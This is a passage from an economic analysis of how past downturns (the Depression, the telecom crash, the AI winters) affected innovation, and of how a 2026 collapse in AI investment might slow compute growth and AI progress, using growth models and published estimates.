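The economic historian Alexander Field argues that Americans nevertheless made faster technological progress in these years than in any comparable period. His main evidence is total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital. If a factory produces more with the same workers and machines, it is probably using better methods. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, compares 1929 with 1941, when the economy came closest to full employment before the war distorted the figures. An earlier estimate,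 which showed slower growth, used 1937 as its end year, when 14.3% of the workforce was unemployed and many firms were still doing badly.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, think Field's figure is too high. Workers were becoming better educated, and the data he used count much of the benefit as better technology.

| Years | Productivity growth per year, Field | Productivity growth per year, Bakker and colleagues |
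|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 1.97% | – |
| 1929–41 | 2.27% | 1.86% |
| 1941–48 | 1.51% | – |
| 1948–60 | – | 1.98% |
| 1960–73 | – | 2.21% |

The 1930s narrowly lose their record on the second set of figures. Over the twelve years, Field's rate gives a total gain of 31% and the lower rate gives 25%, so methods improved quickly on either estimate. Past Speaks' *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s* (2011) quotes him as saying that the United States produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929 with virtually no increase in hours worked or private capital.

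Much of the gain came from existing ideas. Factories finished replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors, a change mostly made in the 1920s. Railways had less capital after 1931, so they reorganised, and their productivity grew by 2.9% a year, up from 1.6% in the 1920s. Governments built highways, bridges and airports, which made road haulage and distribution more efficient. A slump evidently does not stop firms from using known methods, and a shortage of money can push them to do so.

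Research grew as well. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) reports that research and development employed 6,274 people in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Companies founded an average of 73 laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, compared with 66 a year in the previous decade. DuPont's chemists invented nylon and Teflon. Industrial research effort, R in the idea production function, more than quadrupled in thirteen years that included the worst slump in American history.

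The slump did not necessarily help. Corporate laboratories were still new, and companies might have opened even more of them in a prosperous decade. Field attributes part of the record to luck, since chemistry, aviation and electrical engineering were all advancing quickly for reasons largely unrelated to the Depression.

### The inventors who lost their backers

Independent inventors did much worse. They had produced about 70% of American patents in the 1920s, but the number they filed fell by almost half during the Depression and never caught up with the number from companies. The decline had begun before 1929, perhaps because technology was becoming too complicated for people working alone. Babina and colleagues compared counties in the same state to separate the effect of the slump from this trend. Patenting by independent inventors fell 13% more in counties where banks had failed than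 in the others, and the gap lasted seventy years.

Few of these inventors had borrowed from banks. They usually raised money from wealthy people nearby, whose fortunes depended on local land and businesses and often collapsed along with the local bank. Banks had also introduced inventors to investors, so a bank failure could break those connections.

But the lost patents were mostly minor. In total, later patents cited patents from the affected counties as often as before. Many independent inventors also took jobs in companies. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, independent patents fell by 47% in the 1930s and company patents by 9%, but total citations to the county's patents rose by 34%. The published version of the study, *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023), finds that innovation by large firms increased in the areas the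 crisis hit hardest.

Some companies with laboratories suffered too. Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas found in 2014 that companies exposed to failing banks produced fewer and less important patents, especially in industries that relied on outside finance. Most large companies paid for research out of their own profits, which protected the research as long as they stayed in business.

Neither study can show how much innovation the whole country lost. The comparison would overstate the damage if investors moved money from ruined counties to healthy ones, and it would miss any harm the Depression did to inventors everywhere.

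### The crash of 2000 to 2002

The Nasdaq share index, which contains many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Venture capital, which funds start-ups, fell almost as quickly as the money for independent inventors had. Outside health care, it rose from nearly $18 billion in 1998 to nearly $98 billion in 2000, and figures in Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* imply that it was back to about $16 billion by 2002.

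Telecom companies lost the most money. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, trace the boom to new technology and new regulation, which together made demand very hard to forecast. A 1996 law had opened local telephone markets to competition, and many new companies borrowed heavily to build networks. The head of one of them, Level 3, expected internet traffic to double every three or four months, but it doubled about once a year. Over four years, doubling every four months would multiply traffic by 4,096, while doubling every year would multiply it by 16.

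Even that overstates the demand for cables, because much of the network carried telephone calls and private company data, which grew slowly. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that total US demand for long-distance capacity grew about fourfold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, companies increased the amount of installed fibre fivefold, and new equipment could send about 100 times as much data down each strand, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

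Prices for fiber-optic lines collapsed. According to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by June 2001. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies went bankrupt.

| Billions of dollars | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by listed telecom companies | 121 | about 91 | 49 |
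| Research spending by American computing and communications companies | 46.9 | 56.5 | slightly lower |

Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in American spending on information technology in 2001. Other businesses cut back much less. Adjusted for falling prices, total investment in computers, software and communications equipment dropped by 10.7% in 2001, then rose by 4.3% in 2002 and 20.3% in 2003. Research spending by computing and communications companies set a record in 2001, and listed companies then cut theirs by perhaps 4% in 2002. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors at the same pace as before the crash.

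Customers also kept using the technology. Amazon's share price fell by more than 90%, but its sales rose every year, from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3% in 2000 to 42% in early 2006, according to surveys by the Pew Research Center.

### What happened to the fibre

Bankruptcy wiped out the shareholders and much of the debt but left the cables in place. Global Crossing listed $22 billion in assets when it failed, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it in 2003 for $250 million. New owners did not need to earn back the cost of construction, so they could sell capacity cheaply.

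Much of the fibre was dark, meaning nobody had attached the equipment that sends light through it. Digging the trenches had been the expensive part. A company needing more capacity could light an existing strand for a fraction of the cost of laying a new cable, as TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* explains. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) describes internet telephone services beginning to use up the spare fibre, and streaming video and cloud computing followed.

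The surplus cables left by the bubble mainly allowed internet traffic to keep growing for years while companies built very little. According to an estimate quoted in Communications of the ACM, American companies did not lay as much fibre in a year as they had in 2000 until at least 2011, and much of the old fibre was still unused. The bubble probably did not cause the internet boom that came after it, because traffic did not suddenly accelerate when prices fell. Cheap long-distance capacity helped video companies, but most homes still had slow connections, and the surplus cables did not reach them.

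The crash did more lasting harm to the supply of skilled people. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, had about 153,000 employees in 1999 and fewer than 35,000 in 2003, partly because it had sold or spun off divisions. The number of new computer science majors at North American universities with doctoral programmes fell from about 16,000 in 2000 to about 8,000 in 2007, according to an annual survey. Computing companies still grew quickly through most of those years, with help from immigrants and people trained in other subjects.

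### The first AI winter

AI researchers lost funding in the 1970s mainly because they had promised much more than they delivered. Something similar had already happened in machine translation. The US government had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when a committee of scientists reported that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Most of the funding stopped after the report.

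Britain's Science Research Council then asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of automating specific industrial tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He was scathing about the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots and reasoning programs.

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that can choose among ten actions at each step has to consider 10^5 sequences to plan five steps ahead, which takes a tenth of a second at a million sequences per second. To plan twenty steps ahead, it has to consider 10^20, which takes about three million years at the same speed. Programs that worked on toy problems could therefore fail completely on real ones. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied that researchers had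 long known about this and were looking for ways to search only the promising sequences. He was right, but they had not found methods that worked well enough outside narrow problems.

The council cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities. Substantial public funding resumed in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a government effort to strengthen British computing.

American funding fell partly for other reasons. The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, had given AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress required military research to relate directly to a military function, and the agency began to demand practical results. It spent about $15 million over five years on speech recognition. By 1976 a program called Harpy could recognise about a thousand words and had met the project's formal targets, but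 it was slow and accepted only sentences with a restricted grammar. The agency did not fund a planned second stage.

### The second AI winter

AI funding recovered in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of the best known chose the components for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse. Fear of Japanese competition helped persuade the United States to start its own programme, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion over the next decade.

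Expert systems were expensive to maintain. Digital's had more than 10,000 rules by the late 1980s, and engineers had to keep rewriting them as products changed. The programs could not learn and often gave absurd answers to questions their designers had not anticipated. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, decided that expert systems were little more than clever programming and cut AI funding sharply.

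The market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main programming language of AI research, collapsed in 1987. They often cost $70,000 or more, and by then ordinary workstations could run Lisp nearly as well for much less. One of the leading makers went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics, the largest, did so in 1993. Investors lost money because general-purpose chips had improved so fast, but the same improvement made AI research cheaper.

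Japan's Fifth Generation project ended on schedule in 1992 after spending more than $400 million. Its engineers had built fast parallel machines for logical reasoning, but the machines could not hold a conversation and few companies wanted them. Japan's financial bubble had burst by then, but the project would probably have ended anyway because it had missed its most ambitious goals.

In most of these cases, slow progress came before the loss of money, as it does in Vinge's imagined "Age of Failed Dreams". The winters are therefore poor evidence that a shortage of money can stop AI when the research is going well. Funders are most likely to leave when the technology disappoints, and an intelligence explosion is not close then. The American law of 1969 is an exception, since Congress was not reacting to the state of AI.

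### What the second winter cost

Even if disappointment caused the cuts, they could still have delayed later progress. In 1986, just before the second winter, researchers published an effective way to train neural networks with several layers. Neural networks learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, and all of today's leading AI models use them. But large companies did not invest heavily in them until after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin.

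Money alone could not have produced AlexNet in 1990. Training it took about 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have occupied a Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of 1990, for about six years at its theoretical top speed. But by the early 2000s, a few hundred ordinary computers could in principle have done the work in weeks. Researchers would also have needed several improvements in training and a huge collection of labelled images, which nobody assembled until 2009. With generous funding they might have built AlexNet some years sooner, so the winter may have delayed modern AI by between almost no time and about a decade.

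The delay would have been much longer if computers had stopped improving. Intel's leading desktop processor had 275,000 transistors in 1987 and 1.4 billion in 2012, about 5,000 times as many. Office workers, internet users and people who played video games paid for that progress, and AlexNet's creators trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for games. AI now benefits less from other customers' spending, because AI companies are among the most important buyers of advanced chips.

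A few researchers kept working on AI through the winters. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs succeeded with a narrow use, building neural networks that read handwritten cheques for banks. Others called their work machine learning or pattern recognition to avoid the discredited name "artificial intelligence".

### Who pays and what survives

| | Who paid | What survived | What happened next |
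|---|---|---|---|
| Company laboratories, 1930s | Large firms, mostly from profits | Laboratories and staff | Research grew |
| Independent inventors, 1930s | Wealthy local people | Skills, which many took into companies | Their patenting never recovered |
| Telecom networks, 2000–02 | Lenders and shareholders | Fibre | Traffic kept growing, but construction took about a decade to recover |
| AI research, 1970s | Governments | Ideas and a few laboratories | Large grants returned within about ten years |
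| Expert systems and Lisp machines, late 1980s | Companies and defence agencies | Ideas, but little useful hardware | Other methods replaced them |

In recent recessions, as in the 1930s, established firms protected research better than newcomers could. American companies spent $291 billion on research and development in 2008 and $282 billion in 2009, a fall of only 3% in the worst recession since the Second World War. SUERF's *Innovation, Industry Equilibrium, and Discount Rates* finds that when investors demand a higher return for taking risks, American firms put a larger share of their assets into research, but the number of firms falls. Firms that depend on a troubled lender are more exposed. When a large German bank cut its lending during the financial crisis, the companies that relied on it filed fewer patents.

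A technology that works can also survive the failure of the companies that built it. Demand for the internet was still growing in 2002, so there was a reason to buy bankrupt networks. Owners of Lisp machines had no such reason to keep them, partly because computers become obsolete in a few years, while fibre stays useful for decades.

The idea production function gives a rough estimate of how long a slump might delay research. Suppose research effort fell by 60%, as telecom investment did between 2000 and 2002, and stayed at that level for three years before recovering.

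| Fall in research effort for three years | Delay if λ is 0.5 | Delay if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (computing research in 2002) | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60% (telecom investment, 2000–02) | 13 months | 22 months |
| 90% | 2 years | 2 years and 8 months |

These delays are short because the slump is short. A winter as long as the one between 1987 and 2012 would be far more serious, but it would probably happen only if AI disappointed its users for many years. The calculation also assumes that methods and skills survive and that research effort returns to its old level. If chip factories closed or a generation of students chose other careers, the recovery would take longer.

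A slump would also set research back less if AI could do the research. A laboratory that ran out of money in the 1930s had to dismiss its chemists, who might never return to research. If AI models do most of the research, the buyer of a bankrupt laboratory's chips and software could restart it for little more than the cost of electricity and a small staff, as long as the chips were not yet obsolete.

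## A collapse in AI investment

In the AI boom of 2026, as in the telecom boom of the 1990s, companies are borrowing heavily to build capacity before they know what it will earn. But this time customers already use nearly all the existing capacity. If investors withdrew, companies would build fewer data centres, and researchers would have less compute for experiments. The effect on progress would depend on how far AI models could make up for the missing compute by doing more of the research.

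### How companies pay for AI

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the largest hyperscalers, spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

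Hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres mainly out of profits from advertising, shopping and software, but their spending has now almost caught up with the money coming in. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after running the business and paying for new assets, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

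Debt funds a growing share of AI investment. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank expects AI businesses to need even more finance in 2027.

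It also estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. An off-balance-sheet commitment is a promise to pay that does not appear as debt in a company's accounts. Meta, for example, is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and has promised to rent them when they open in 2028 and 2029.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warned that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Nvidia, for example, has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres, as *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) describes. If those customers failed, Nvidia would lose sales and investments at the same time. It now promises to be more selective about such deals.

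### Nervous investors and full data centres

AI shares and bonds have been falling since October. On 5 November, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Three days later, the economist Paul Krugman reported that hyperscaler shares were 27% below their peak (Krugman, 2026, *After the Bubble Bursts*). The Nasdaq then dropped 10% in a week, its worst since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value before prices partly recovered. Some of the causes had little to do with AI's prospects, such as rising interest rates and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a personal scandal. The board soon reinstated him.

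Lenders distinguish sharply between borrowers. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) and CFi.CN's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026) summarise a Reuters analysis of bond spreads, the extra interest that investors demand over a safe benchmark. The last column shows how much the typical change in spread would add to the cost of borrowing $10 billion.

| Borrower | Rise in spread over three months (percentage points) | Extra interest per year on $10 billion |
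|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 | $15 million |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 | $30 million |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 | $118 million |
| Oracle | 1.78 | $178 million |
| Specialised AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave | 5.57 | $557 million |

Demand for compute has not weakened. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027" (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). The price of renting its older Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle's AI chips were in use 97.9% of the time, and its customers paid 20% more to renew expired contracts.

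This is good evidence against a glut like the one in fibre, but it does not prove that the investment will be profitable. Some of the biggest customers are AI developers that spend investors' money as well as their own revenue. If investors stopped backing them, part of the demand would disappear. Stephanie Link, an investment manager, has cut her forecast of data-centre spending by 2030 from $7 trillion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion.

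### From lost confidence to slower research

When investors lose confidence, capital first becomes more expensive. Lenders charge higher interest, and a company whose share price has fallen must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. The specialised cloud companies' bonds now yield about 17.5%, up from roughly 12% three months earlier, assuming benchmark rates did not change. A company repaying a $10 billion loan in equal instalments over six years would pay about $2.4 billion a year at 12% and $2.8 billion at 17.5%.

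That increase of about 16% is smaller than the recent rise in the price of using old chips. AI hardware has to earn back its cost within a few years, so interest matters less than it did for fibre. A company with customers waiting could still build at these interest rates. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all.

Companies would then build fewer data centres, though the largest could keep building. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow over the past year was still positive, so without new loans they could probably keep spending at about that year's average rate, but not reach a trillion dollars in 2027. The specialised companies would have to cut their spending much more.

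A collapse in investment could take anywhere from a few months to two years to affect compute. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so projects that already have funding will keep opening in 2027. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. UBS was considering political opposition, but a shortage of money would take a similar time to affect capacity. The effect could come sooner if companies short of cash cancelled their chip orders and left buildings empty, since chips are installed last.

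Total compute would keep growing even after a large cut in spending. If the four hyperscalers cut their spending by 60%, as telecom companies did after 2000, it would fall from about $730 billion to $290 billion a year. That is still more than the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024. Total compute would shrink only if companies retired old chips faster than they installed new ones.

Slower growth in compute would still hurt research. AI researchers usually test an idea by training small models with and without it, then repeat the test on larger models, because some methods stop working at a larger scale. With less compute, they have to test fewer ideas or rely on smaller models, so they find fewer improvements. A developer short of money might also give paying customers priority over experiments when allocating compute. Its next large training run would then have less compute than planned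 and rely on worse methods.

### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the last steps of this process into equations. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on the compute used in training, C, multiplied by the quality of the methods, A. Doubling either has the same effect, so

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

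where γ (gamma) is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more of either.

They then apply the idea production function to A, but replace research effort R with the compute used for experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

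If training and experiments take fixed shares of total compute, C and E grow at the same rate. Combining the equations gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, so the factor γ × (1 + λ/β) must have been roughly constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

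Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Developers trained the models in each family with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a graph of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after an adjustment for models that had used their training compute inefficiently.

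The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8 times if methods do not change. Extra compute for experiments also improves methods. If λ/β is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI, ten times as much compute lengthens the horizon nearly eightfold when both effects are counted.

The test covers a ten-thousandfold range of compute but only two model families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The line also flattens slightly for the largest models. In the main forecast, a slowdown delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by two years. If the flattening is a real sign of diminishing returns, the delay grows to seven years.

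Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as the press reported them in 2025. Under these plans, compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would first succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% seven years later than the trend suggested. The forecast delays don't depend on a crash, since OpenAI expected to keep increasing its spending.

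The forecast's dates are outdated because it starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, and horizons have grown faster than that. At the forecast's pace, GPT-5's horizon of just over two hours in August 2025 would have grown to about 10 hours by November 2026. On METR's new tasks, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The rule of proportion can still be applied to the newer figures. Going from 27 hours to a working month, or about 167 hours, takes 2.6 doublings, which is about 9.5 months at the current pace. If compute growth halved, it would take 19 months. The doubling time would then be 7.2 months, so the slowdown would only return AI to its 2019 to 2025 pace.

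A deeper bust would have a larger effect. Suppose total compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate in MacAskill's paper, so that chips installed in the past year provide 60% of it. The table shows the results of applying the proportional rule for three years if nobody retires any chips.

| Compute installed each year | Total compute after three years (today = 1) | Time horizon after three years |
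|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 15.6 | About 28,000 hours |
| Stays at this year's level | 2.8 | 360 hours |
| Falls by 60% and stays there | 1.7 | 106 hours |
| Falls to zero | 1.0 | 27 hours |

The first figure is about 14 years of full-time work, which is too far to extrapolate reliably. But the other rows show how much a boom depends on growth. If companies merely stopped increasing the amount of compute they install, horizons would grow about 13-fold in three years instead of a thousandfold.

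The last row is too pessimistic because the rule describes a steady state, and methods would keep improving for some time on a fixed amount of compute. If methods improve threefold a year now and β is 1, they would still improve about 4.3-fold over three years without any new chips, compared with 27-fold if compute kept growing. A 4.3-fold gain would roughly double the time horizon, based on the slope Whitfill and colleagues measured.

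### Whether AI research can speed up without more compute

The model leaves out researchers, human or AI, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute, not labour, limits research. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They also tried a version with human but not AI researchers, in which halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

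If AI researchers can substitute for compute, they could keep improving methods during a bust, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the company can produce. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

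The next table uses the standard equation for such cases, with equal weight on labour and compute. It shows how much research effort would grow if AI increased labour a hundredfold while compute stayed the same. The last column gives the condition on r, the returns to research, for an explosion without more compute.

| σ | Growth in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold | r above 1 |
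| 1 | 10-fold | r above 2 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |
| 0 | None | β below 0 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Using this reasoning, they estimated σ at 2.58.

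But models also became much larger, and so did the experiments needed to improve them. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments each company could afford to run at close to the size of the best models. These experiments became more expensive relative to pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, apparently because they could not do without it. In this version σ was about zero. An explosion on existing chips is plausible if the first version is right, but very unlikely if the second is.

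The data cannot show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. For one calculation in the time-horizon paper, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of the total, which would make research compute nine times as large as training compute, a ratio 27 times as high. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

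Estimates from past behaviour can also mislead if they take a company's present mix of compute and labour as the starting point. Suppose a company had today's chips and a single slow researcher. If σ is below 1, this method would imply that even a million fast researchers could make the company only a few times more productive. The real gain would be much larger, because one slow researcher could make almost no use of the chips. AI companies have increased compute much faster than staff, so they may already be short of labour. If so, more AI researchers could help a great deal before compute became the limit.

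In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, considers compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, but he thinks one could still go some way. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These gains would come entirely from better software, so a halt in data-centre construction would not prevent them.

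Human labour may also be a limit. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do a fraction α of research tasks and people must do the rest. However much AI labour is available, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the amount of human labour and σ now measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the ceiling is 100 times what the human staff could do alone. With 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, capacity would be about 93 times the human level. If a bust then halved the AI labour, capacity would fall only to about 86. Once people are the bottleneck, losing some compute for running AI researchers does little harm.

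The most recent estimate suggests that a bust would still slow AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress could accelerate with no growth in compute or human labour. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They call this a rough calculation and think the figure has been rising.

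METR's figures since then give reason to expect it to rise further. In OpenAI's record up to 2025, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months. The proportional rule could explain this only if compute were also growing about tenfold a year. But METR's evaluators attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. If they are right, AI labour is already producing some of the progress that the model assigns to compute, and the table of deep busts overstates the damage.

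So a bust could come too late. An investment collapse now might not fully affect data centres until 2028. By January of that year, horizons would have doubled three or four times at the current pace, and the 9% figure may have passed 15%. A collapse that also stopped chip purchases would take effect sooner and have a better chance of slowing research before AI could continue it on existing hardware.

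### What would soften a bust

Existing AI chips would keep running if investors stopped paying for new ones. Google expects its servers and network equipment to last six years, and its data centres between seven and forty. If nobody made another AI chip and each existing one ran for six years, 60% of the world's compute would still be working after five years, because most of it was installed so recently, during the boom. Owners would keep using the chips even if they never earned back the purchase price, as happened with the fibre networks. CoreWeave's older chips have been gaining value, partly because customers cannot get enough new ones.

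Compute would also get cheaper. In a glut, data-centre owners would compete for customers and bankrupt companies would sell their chips at a discount, so an AI developer with cash could run more experiments for the same money. If customers used AI less, companies could also move chips from serving customers to research. Better software can also free up resources for research. Meta expects its Muse agent to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it does, Meta could serve the same users at less than a tenth of the cost and spend the savings on research.

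These reserves would mostly help the large companies. A developer that depended on investors might have no money to take advantage of low prices, and a company that bought chips might use them for something other than research. By the end of September, Google had promised $924 billion of future purchases. These commitments should keep suppliers in business if Google can pay, but they would leave it less money for research in a deep slump.

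Governments might also step in by guaranteeing loans, buying shares in troubled companies, or signing long contracts for compute. The United States has already invested in one struggling technology company, taking a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. But that November, OpenAI's finance chief quickly withdrew her suggestion that the government might guarantee financing for AI chips, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

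Governments would find a general rescue hard to afford. The four hyperscalers' annual spending is approaching the American defence budget. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' ability to respond to shocks, and central banks that are fighting inflation have less freedom to cut interest rates. Krugman expects the policy response to an AI bust to be too weak to prevent a painful recession. A bailout would also be unpopular with voters who have just supported limits on data centres.

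Continuing only the most advanced research would be much cheaper. At 2025 prices, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings and power, and bankrupt owners would probably sell them for less. A government could buy them without rescuing any shareholders. The American and Chinese governments both have a strong reason to do so, since each would worry that the other might continue. China's government could also use its influence over banks to keep them lending. If the bust comes while governments still regard AI as a contest, they are therefore likely to rescue a few leading projects, but much less likely to rescue the whole industry.

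### From a fall in shares to an economic collapse

A fall in AI share prices does not by itself take money away from research. Shareholders lose wealth, but a company keeps its cash, chips and customers. In the week when the Nasdaq fell 10%, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Baker (2026) reports in *On the Money* that shares in Google's parent company rose slightly in the week of the midterm elections, while shares in specialised AI cloud companies fell sharply. Investors were mostly turning away from the companies that most needed to raise money from them.

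A fall in share prices matters more if it leads to a credit crisis. The Bank of England found that the recent turmoil had spread little to other markets. In a worse shock, however, hedge funds that lose heavily on AI shares might also have to sell government bonds. Companies unconnected with AI would then find it harder to borrow. AI investment has also been supporting economic growth, so the economy would lose that support just as credit became scarce. Krugman thinks a burst AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession, probably worse than the one after the dot-com crash, with several years of high unemployment.

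A recession would hurt even the companies that could have survived a fall in their share prices. Hyperscalers pay for AI with income from advertisers, shoppers and businesses, all of whom would spend less. Some employers would try to save money by replacing workers with AI, which would support demand for it, but others would cancel AI projects that had not yet paid off. Compute would then probably grow more slowly for several years, as in the middle rows of the table of deep busts.

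An economic collapse would stop growth in compute altogether only if it shut the leading chip factories or left nobody able to buy their output. Even the Great Depression did not stop large companies from expanding their research. The collapse would also have to leave both the United States and Chinese governments unable to pay for a few large data centres. A war or a breakdown in trade that cut off Taiwan's chips could stop that growth more easily than a financial crisis, because money cannot quickly replace a missing factory.

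## Published odds that AI progress will be derailed

A war that cut off Taiwan's chips might slow AI more than any financial crisis, but how much this matters depends on how likely such a war is. Few forecasters have estimated the odds of such events. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is one of the most detailed attempts, and gives separate odds that regulation, war, pandemics or economic depression will derail progress.

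### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Open Philanthropy defined roughly as AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and took human cost to be $25 an hour. They divided the path to it into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier steps succeeded.

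| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
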